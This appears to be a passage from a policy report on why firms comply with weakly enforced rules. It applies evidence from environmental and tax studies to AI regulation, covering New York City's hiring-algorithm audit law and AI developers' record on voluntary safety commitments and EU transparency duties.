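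A regulator can also gain leverage by bargaining across several rules. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest that an agency may overlook violations in some areas in return for compliance in others. If a firm has two duties that cost $15 each and the maximum fine for breaching either is $10, it will breach both and pay $20 in fines, even if the agency catches every violation. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept because complying costs only $15. The firm then complies with one rule instead of neither, and the agency collects no fines.

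### Exposure loss

Exposure loss, the damage to a violator's business and goodwill when people find out, is probably the most popular explanation for why companies obey weakly enforced rules, but the evidence on pollution gives it little support. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured how much market value companies lost after violating environmental laws. The losses were about as large as the legal penalties, which left little to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the original data and with newer data, and both times found that the average reputational penalty was statistically insignificant.

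*Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* estimates that firms caught falsifying their accounts lose over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. It defines reputational loss as the fall in expected future cash flows when investors, customers and suppliers change the terms on which they deal with the firm.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that fraud harms the people a company does business with, while pollution mostly harms strangers. An investor deceived about profits has good reason to distrust the company's next accounts, but a polluting mill's customers still get the same paper. If this is right, what a company loses when it is exposed depends less on how much harm it does than on whether the victims can take their business elsewhere.

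### Misjudged odds and moral norms

Firms might also comply because they overestimate their chances of being caught, or because they think they should obey the law. These motives are hard to separate in the field, so researchers have turned to laboratory games about tax.

In *Why Do People Pay Taxes* (Alm, McClelland and Schulze, 1992), students received an income, decided how much of it to declare and paid 40% tax on what they declared. Anyone caught in a random audit paid a fine of 15 times the unpaid tax. The experimenters doubled the group's tax revenue and divided it equally among the members. The table gives the results for instructions in neutral language, as Fonseca and Myles report them in *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*. The expected fines are calculated from the experiment's design.

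| Chance of an audit | Expected fine per $1 of unpaid tax | Average share of income declared |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 20% |
| 2% | $0.30 | 50% |
| 10% | $1.50 | 67% |

At a 2% chance of an audit, a student who evaded $1 of tax could expect to pay 30 cents in fines, so evasion saved money on average. Students still declared half their income. Part of the reason may have been the group fund, which gave them something back for their taxes, but they still declared 44% when the experimenters removed that benefit by multiplying the fund by zero. Multiplying the fund by six raised the figure to 59%. Alm and colleagues conclude that some people give too much weight to a small chance of an audit, and that people also pay because they value what their taxes buy.

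The students complied more than the theory predicts in some cases and less in others. At a 10% chance of an audit, evading $1 cost $1.50 on average, yet they still left a third of their income undeclared. As in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, incentives changed behaviour in the predicted direction, but much less sharply than the calculation implies. The 20% declared with no audits is harder to interpret because, as Fonseca and Myles point out, some students may not have believed that audits were impossible.

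Uncertainty about the chance of an audit can also increase compliance. In a related experiment in the same survey, students who knew the chance was 4% declared 26% of their income, while those who knew only that it was either 2% or 6% declared 48%. But when the game included a group fund, the same uncertainty slightly reduced compliance, from 56% to 52%. Keeping firms uncertain about audits is therefore not a dependable way to increase compliance.

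Evidence is mixed on whether moral norms explain the extra compliance. Fonseca and Myles describe a 1986 experiment in which Baldry offered people the same payoffs either as a tax decision or as a plain gamble. In the gamble, every player bet the maximum in every round. In the tax version, players evaded in 72 of 104 decisions and declared everything in the rest. Alm and colleagues, however, found no difference in compliance between neutral instructions and instructions with loaded terms, and concluded that believing evasion is wrong does not by itself explain compliance. But their loaded instructions emphasised audits and the consequences of evasion, so they may not have appealed to anyone's conscience.

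Norms may also depend on what other people do. *Tax Morale and Conditional Cooperation* (Torgler and Frey, 2006) used surveys from 30 European countries and found that people's willingness to pay tax was closely related to how much evasion they thought there was. Part of this link may come from tax evaders excusing themselves by believing that everyone evades. In a 1985 laboratory experiment, Spicer and Hero told students that earlier players had paid 10%, 50% or 90% of their taxes, but the figure made no significant difference to how much the students paid.

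Students playing for a few dollars are very different from a company's board, and even for ordinary taxpayers it is doubtful that behaviour in the laboratory matches behaviour in real life. *Taxperiments* (Muehlbacher and Kirchler, 2016) describes a comparison in which people's behaviour in a tax experiment had almost no correlation with how tax officers classified them, although other comparisons have been more encouraging. For firms, Heyes relies on both anecdotes and statistics. When researchers estimate how firms' reporting depends on enforcement and then set enforcement to zero in their equations, the equations usually still predict some honest reporting. He also cites a study of environmental reporting that attributes honesty largely to the peculiarities of top managers.

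### Fear of a stricter law

Firms may obey a weak law to avoid a stricter one. If legislators see widespread violations, they may add inspections, raise fines or require approval before a product goes on sale. This motive is plausible but the hardest to test, because no experimenter can choose which industries face a credible threat of legislation. Free riding also weakens the motive, since a stricter law would burden every firm in the industry, while each firm keeps all the money it saves by violating the current one. The owner of one paper mill among hundreds can reasonably assume that the mill's conduct won't change what legislators do.

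Firms can also have the opposite motive. Cason and Gangadharan mention a theory that some firms comply to encourage regulators to set higher standards for the whole industry, which would raise their rivals' costs.

### How much of the puzzle is real?

Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, doubt that firms comply more than the expected penalty predicts, which all these explanations assume. They traced the claim of high compliance through the literature and found that much of it led back to Harrington's paper and a few American sources from the late 1970s and early 1980s. One of those sources contained evidence of widespread violations. Even high compliance would be a paradox only if complying cost more than the expected penalty, and reliable data on firms' costs are scarce. Once a plant has bought its filters and trained its staff, obeying an emission limit may cost little.

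Nyborg and Telle examined Norwegian records from 1992 to 2002 and also found that serious, persistent violations were rare despite limited enforcement, but less serious violations were common. Firms that had to file annual reports received an inspection about once every 27 months on average, and the agency considered prosecution after only 3% of inspections. From 1997, when the agency began recording violations directly, inspectors found at least one violation in 79% of inspections, and 93% of the inspected firms had one at some point. They found major violations in 12% of inspections.

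The agency's enforcement policy fits this pattern. The agency normally began with a warning letter and took no further action if the firm showed it had fixed the problem. Firms therefore faced almost no penalty for minor violations. A firm that ignored a warning about a serious violation faced fines, loss of its permit or prosecution, and nearly every firm the agency formally accused received a criminal penalty. Some fines reached several hundred thousand euros, and the maximum prison sentence was 15 years. Most firms responded to this threat. After an inspection bad enough for the inspector to recommend prosecution or more frequent visits, 76% of firms got one of the two best ratings at the next inspection.

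On this account, firms respond to penalties much as Becker predicted, and the paradox appears only when researchers combine minor and serious violations in one compliance rate. Nyborg and Telle limit their finding to Norway and accept that the paradox may exist elsewhere. In the published version of their paper, *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), they conclude that unexpectedly high compliance is a hypothesis, not an established fact.

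Compliance is also hard to measure because firms supply much of the data themselves. Heyes cites an estimate that American state agencies required self-reports from 28% of air pollution sources and 84% of water pollution sources. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) measured how much such reports can miss. Norway's environmental agency randomly assigned importers of products such as toys and electronics to either a visit from an official or a self-audit, with the same form used for both. Officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, but self-audits revealed violations at only 30% of firms. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same share of violating firms, so self-audits seem to have missed more than four in ten of them. Some of these firms may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied, but in either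 case their self-reports overstate compliance.

But in Nyborg and Telle's data, Norwegian firms also admitted a violation in 57% of their annual self-reports and a serious violation in 14%. Admitting a problem usually led to a warning, while deliberate misreporting was a serious crime. In effect, Norway offered the kind of reduced penalty for confessing that Kaplow and Shavell analysed.

### Adding exposure loss to the example

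The developer in the previous section's example published its safety framework, hid an incident and launched its model early. Suppose it would also lose $5 million in business and goodwill if the public learned of a violation, and that the public is as likely to learn of one as the state is to detect it.

| Duty | Cost of complying | Expected loss from disobeying, fine only | Expected loss with $5 million exposure loss | Does it comply now? |
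|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework | $50,000 | $95,000 | $4.85 million | Yes |
| Report the incident | $500,000 | $30,000 | $1.53 million | Yes |
| Delay the launch | $20 million | $10,000 | $510,000 | No |

Reporting the incident is now the cheaper choice, because not reporting it carries a 0.3 chance of losing $5 million, or $1.5 million on average, before any fine. The developer still wouldn't delay the launch, because the chance of detection is one in ten and the loss from exposure would have to reach about $200 million to make waiting worthwhile.

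The result for incident reporting is fragile because a report can itself make the incident public. If news of a reported incident did as much damage as news of a hidden one, reporting would cost less than hiding only if the chance of the report becoming public were below about 21%. California's confidentiality rule lowers that chance. Hiding would also become cheaper than reporting if the developer could reduce the chance of detection to below about 10%.

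### Which explanations apply to AI developers?

Harrington's mechanism needs a regulator that inspects firms repeatedly and treats them according to their record. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to inspect developers under SB 53, so it cannot inspect past violators more often. From 2027, New York's new office could use a weak version of the mechanism by letting only developers with good records send their risk summaries less often, but less paperwork is a small reward. The European Commission is better placed, since it can evaluate general-purpose models directly and could examine past violators more closely. Even there, sorting firms by record matters less than it did for pollution, because its main advantage is that it lets a few inspectors cover thousands of plants, whereas a regulator with the necessary powers and expertise could watch every large AI developer.

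The Norwegian explanation does not fit the American laws well either. Norway's agency could be patient with minor violations because it had severe penalties in reserve. California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, even for persistent violators. The state can also sue under other laws, as it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so a developer that fears such a suit has more to lose than the SB 53 fine.

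Exposure loss doesn't depend on inspections, and it is likely to be large for leading AI developers. Journalists, researchers and competitors follow them closely and would probably notice a missing safety framework. But the pollution studies suggest that exposure loss may be smaller for the most dangerous failures. Customers may leave a developer that leaks their data, but they have less reason to leave over a cyberattack on someone else, which doesn't affect their own service. Much of what a developer does with a model internally is also hidden from customers. Exposure loss should therefore give developers more reason to meet visible duties and protect their customers than to protect the public from hidden risks.

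Fear of stricter law probably affects a few large developers more than it affected thousands of polluters. A scandal at one leading AI company could prompt legislation by itself, so each developer has reason to think its own conduct could make a difference. Suppose a stricter law would cost a developer $200 million, and exposure of an early launch would make that law 5 percentage points more likely. The expected loss from exposure then rises by $10 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, this adds only $1 million to the expected cost of launching early. Developers also have to find the threat credible. Legislators in California and New York cut the maximum penalties in their bills by nine-tenths, though Illinois later added compulsory audits.

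Misjudged odds of a penalty are a weaker basis for compliance. A large developer can pay lawyers to estimate those odds, which students in a laboratory can't do. The new laws have little enforcement history, so developers may well be cautious at first, but this caution is likely to fade if violations go unpunished. Similarly, in the lenient group of Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, where cheating was profitable, compliance was 11% overall but only 4% in the later rounds, when the students had more experience.

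Norms may matter a good deal at companies that employ many safety researchers, but their effect is hard to forecast when a law covers only a few companies. Among thousands of industrial plants, unusually honest and unusually careless managers roughly cancel out, so a regulator can plan around the average. If a law covers five developers, one of them could stop complying under a new chief executive who cares less about the rules, which would lower the compliance rate by 20 percentage points.

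## What happened when New York City let employers decide whether its hiring-algorithm law covered them?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with certain software to get it tested for bias and publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It deals with discrimination, not catastrophic risk, but it has a much longer record than the state laws on frontier AI.

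New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it assesses.

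The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, the most-selected group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a very low ratio and keep using the tool. But under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

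The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a full year could cost up to about $547,500. Missing notices count as separate violations, so in theory the total could be higher.

### Who decides whether the law applies?

An external auditor conducts the audit. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. As written, this is a stricter check than anything in California's SB 53. But the employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and the auditor has no part in that decision.

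Under the city's rules, coverage depends on how the employer uses the software. A tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Suppose an employer gives a résumé-scoring program's output 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and references 20%. It needs an audit, but it wouldn't if it gave the interview 40%, the score 35% and references 25%. Applicants can't see these weights, and an employer can avoid the law by changing them, or perhaps just by describing them differently.

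An employer that exempts itself posts nothing. Unlike a provider under the EU AI Act, it doesn't have to register its tool or record its reasons.

### The first count

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure compliance. In October and November 2023, the researchers had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

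The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both, and nine had published just one. Some of those nine may still have obeyed the law, which lets employers send the notice directly to applicants. The students wouldn't have seen those notices because they never applied for a job.

Only 18 of the 391 employers, or 4.6%, posted audits, but the compliance rate could be higher because the law may not have applied to most of the 391. If it covered only 20 of them, including all 18 that posted audits, 90% of covered employers had posted one, and if it covered 200, including the same 18, 9% had. Readers can't tell from the study which figure is closer. The law may not even have covered all 18, since one of them posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

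The figure is also a poor estimate of how many New York employers post audits. The researchers drew the 391 employers mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and these tend to offer professional jobs. They also added employers from a pilot study that had collected posted audits, which probably raised the share.

Wright and colleagues coined the term null compliance for the uncertainty about silent employers. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website:

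- it doesn't use a hiring tool;
- it uses one but hasn't heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool is exempt;
- it is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one;
- it has an audit but has decided not to post it;
- it sends its notices by email or post;
- it has published the documents where nobody can find them.

The researchers received 26 replies to their emails. In 23 of them, the employer said the law did not apply to it. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City in order to comply. An employer that does this obeys the law, but outsiders can't distinguish it from one that ignores the law, because neither publishes audit results.

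### Why pay for an audit and not post it?

Almost all the published results were good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues, in interviews for a companion study, that many hiring tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

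Legal advice could explain this, because posting an audit with a bad ratio gives plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may tell clients that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than posting such an audit. They did not see such advice, and they acknowledge that their data cannot prove that employers withhold bad results. But the auditors' accounts make it likely that some do.

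Suppose posting a bad audit makes a lawsuit 5 percentage points more likely, and a lawsuit would cost the employer $2 million. Posting then costs $100,000 on average. Even if the penalty for not posting were a full year of daily fines at the highest rate, posting would be cheaper only if the employer thought its chance of paying that penalty was above about 18%. An employer with a good audit has much less to lose by posting. The law makes disclosure mandatory, but when enforcement is weak it works much like the voluntary disclosure that Polinsky and Shavell analysed, in which firms publish good results and withhold bad ones.

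The legal risk has changed since that study. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which are based on unequal results without proof of intent. But in December 2025, New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law. An employer with a bad audit now has less to fear from the federal government, but state law still gives it a reason to keep the audit private.

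### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

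Nobody has established how many of the 17 potential violations would be upheld at a hearing. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concerned matters such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and how companies posted the results. The agency could have used its formal workbook for judging such cases and consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither in these reviews.

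Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. So the agency reviewed only employers that had at least tried to comply. A company that posted a flawed audit was more likely to attract the agency's attention than one that posted none, and an employer that understood this would have had another reason not to post one.

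The agency had told the city council much of this itself. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. She promised an "education-first approach" and said the agency had not received many complaints.

### Why hardly anyone complained

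The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post about the Comptroller's audit, says the agency received only two complaints in two years. It also says that when the auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, only three were routed correctly. DLA Piper likewise reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted. In one test, an operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

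Better call routing would help, but most people who might complain never call. A rejected applicant first has to suspect that software was involved. An employer that fails to send the required notice removes the most likely source of that suspicion, which makes the violation harder to detect. Even an applicant who knows about the software can't tell whether it counted for more than the interview, and so can't tell whether the law applied. In its guidance, the city also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, according to Buck, a consultancy. Someone who received no notice is unlikely to know either.

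The same agency gets far more complaints about sick leave, partly because workers know immediately when they ask for a paid sick day and don't get one. *FY 2027 Preliminary Budget Hearing*, Hearing Hearings' unofficial record of a city council session, reports 525 complaints under the sick-leave law in 2025 alone, which led to 305 investigations. Some of the difference is expected, since far more people are entitled to sick leave than encounter a covered hiring tool. But the hiring law drew only two complaints in two years, so we can infer very little from them about how many employers broke it.

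Researchers and auditors disagree about whether the agency could have looked for violations without first receiving complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to do this. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the agency is allowed to but rarely does. The agency's reply supports the auditors, since the agency defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources, not a lack of power.

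The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, closer review of bias audits and more help from the technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

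### What has the city done in 2026?

The agency's enforcement has become far more aggressive, though mostly under other laws. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026) reports that the agency sent letters about sick leave to more than 56,000 employers in February 2026. It also began comparing employers' payroll records with typical sick-leave use and treating unusually low use as evidence of a violation. In September it reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay.

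The sick-leave method would be hard to apply to hiring software. The agency could estimate normal sick-leave use from a national survey that covered access to paid leave, but nobody knows what share of employers should be posting bias audits.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's review of Levine's first ten months, describes two steps that could matter more for Local Law 144. The agency has a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and in the autumn it issued a policy statement warning companies not to use algorithms in ways that harm workers or consumers. The review lists Local Law 144 among the laws the agency enforces but mentions no fine under it. No confirmed fine under the law had come to light by early December 2026, although the city could have imposed one without announcing it.

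Employers also still decide whether the law covers them. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the agency's planned rule changes from July 2026 to June 2027, and none of them concern the hiring-tool rules. In City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council ordered a study of hiring algorithms, but only of their effects on the city's own employees.

### Do few employers use covered tools?

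In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. There may be little to find, because the city's definition is narrow, and an employer that treats a software score as one of several factors can easily fall outside it. Wright and colleagues found no vendor offering a tool that completely replaces human judgment in hiring. Some employers have also stopped using the software to avoid auditing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), which counted about 25 companies with audits more than a year after the law took effect.

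This defence probably explains much of the silence, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains nearly all of it. Surveys cited by Wright and colleagues suggest that AI use in recruitment is widespread and growing fast, though they don't show how many employers give it enough weight to trigger the law. The 23 employers that said they were exempt were judging their own cases, and a company that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to answer the email. The auditors' clients that paid for audits of covered tools and then posted nothing were violating the law if they kept using those tools in the city.

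The agency's statement is even weaker evidence. Applicants could not see most violations, and three-quarters of test calls were misdirected, so the agency might have received a handful of complaints whether five employers in the city were breaking the law or 500. It would have learned more by asking a random sample of employers which hiring software they use and how much weight they give its output. Levine's data division may have the skills for such a survey, but the agency would need to check some of the answers against employers' records, because employers would be describing their own hiring decisions.

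## What did AI developers do when no penalty could be imposed?

AI developers made several sets of public safety promises before any frontier AI law existed. Then, for a year from August 2025, they had binding duties in the EU that no authority could enforce with fines. The expected penalty was zero in both cases, so the companies acted for other reasons, such as conviction, commercial interest, or fear of losses from exposure or of a stricter law. Their record gives a baseline for judging what even a weak penalty adds.

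### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their models and on public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, then searched for evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

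The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermark audio and images or make their origin traceable | 92% |
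| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives 17% for weight security, apparently because it counts Palantir as zero, while the full results give Palantir 100%. Either way, no commitment scored lower. The 92% for watermarking is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

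Under the commitment to report publicly, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards descriptions of capabilities, which also serve as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information about risks with the government.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had acted, but the company may have acted without disclosing it. Only the public-reporting commitment included a promise to publish anything. The scores for weight security are probably the most understated, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Other scores may be too generous. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on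 its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies sometimes gave themselves more credit than the study did. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding people who find flaws, but never specified that its scheme covered AI systems.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six may have scored higher because they had more to lose from being exposed, since they include the developers that journalists and politicians watch most closely. But the commitments also suited them better. A promise to guard model weights means little at a company that hardly develops models. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a signatory that never built one had nothing to comply with.

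The study also doesn't show how much of this the companies would have done without the promises. OpenAI, for example, would surely have described GPT-4's abilities anyway. The 53% measures how far the companies' published conduct matched their promises to the White House, and the effect of the promises themselves may have been much smaller.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

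Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up, had published frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Naver, a South Korean internet company, published one in 2024, and Amazon and the Emirati company G42 followed in 2025, according to the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Nvidia and xAI published theirs in early 2025, several in the last days before the summit. xAI's was only a draft. The company promised a final version within three months but took about six.

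That makes 12 of the 20 signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that the other eight still had no framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight were the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some of them could argue that they build nothing near the frontier and so have no severe risks to manage. As with New York's silent employers, outsiders can't easily tell whether such a company has a valid reason or has broken its promise.

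Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria that drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers accept may be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem is that many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

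Even clear promises need checking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance.

Pausing development was the most expensive promise for developers to keep. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to do so. Competition may well be part of the reason. A company that withdraws a voluntary pledge before having to act on it never breaks it, and will look compliant to anyone who compares its conduct only with its current framework.

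### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document describing a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

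In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including checks by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The Seoul commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline for publishing a model's test results, so Google could meet its own standard for timely publication while missing its critics' standard. Google also decided when its duty to publish began by calling the release experimental, much as New York's employers decide whether the hiring law covers their software. If Google had tested the model as it said, it delayed only the disclosure. But members of the public used the model for three weeks with only Google's word that it had been tested.

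### Have developers become more open?

Two recurring indexes follow developers over several years. One is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about a model, the data and computing power used to build it, and its use. It began with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), in which ten developers averaged 37, according to *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), a critical explainer from The AI Downside. The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

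Some of that fall may come from how companies were scored. The index's team designed new indicators for 2025, and the set of companies has changed between editions. The team asked 23 companies to submit reports, but only seven did, and it compiled reports for another six. A company that didn't take part may have scored lower because the team couldn't find what it had published.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, but was among the signatories that had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments. The index mostly measures how open a company is about how it builds its models, and a company can be very open about that without saying what it would do if a model became dangerous.

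The other index, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, tries to grade safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. An expert panel grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

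The top grade has barely changed. Anthropic also led the first edition in 2024, with a C, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The lower rankings change quickly. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Grades may change partly because companies change what they tell the graders. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, noted that five companies had answered its survey for the first time.

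Companies score much higher for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks. With an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0, the area grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) average about 1.6 for information sharing and 0.4 for existential safety. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. This fits the idea that firms neglect duties outsiders can't see, but existential safety is also much harder than publishing a report, and nobody yet knows how to do it well. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

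Public scores could also fall while developers disclose more in total. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws, such as the EU's rules, and voluntary commitments favour this.

### Europe's year without fines

Providers of new general-purpose models had to comply with the EU AI Act from August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

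A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, gives providers one way to demonstrate compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither choice removed any legal duty, because a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

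The European Commission states that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it. The public can see who signed but can check little of the implementation, because providers send their risk assessments to the AI Office in confidence.

Compliance with the duty to publish a summary of training data is much easier to check. Providers fill in a six-page template from the AI Office, which asks about public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Yet OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released important models by December 2025,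 as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four providers had published summaries as of March 2026, all for small or open-source models.

This is surprising given the reasoning in the earlier sections. The document is short, anyone can see when it is missing, and the press had reported that it was missing, so leading developers should have published early to avoid losses from exposure. They also had a legal duty to publish, which they never had under the White House commitments.

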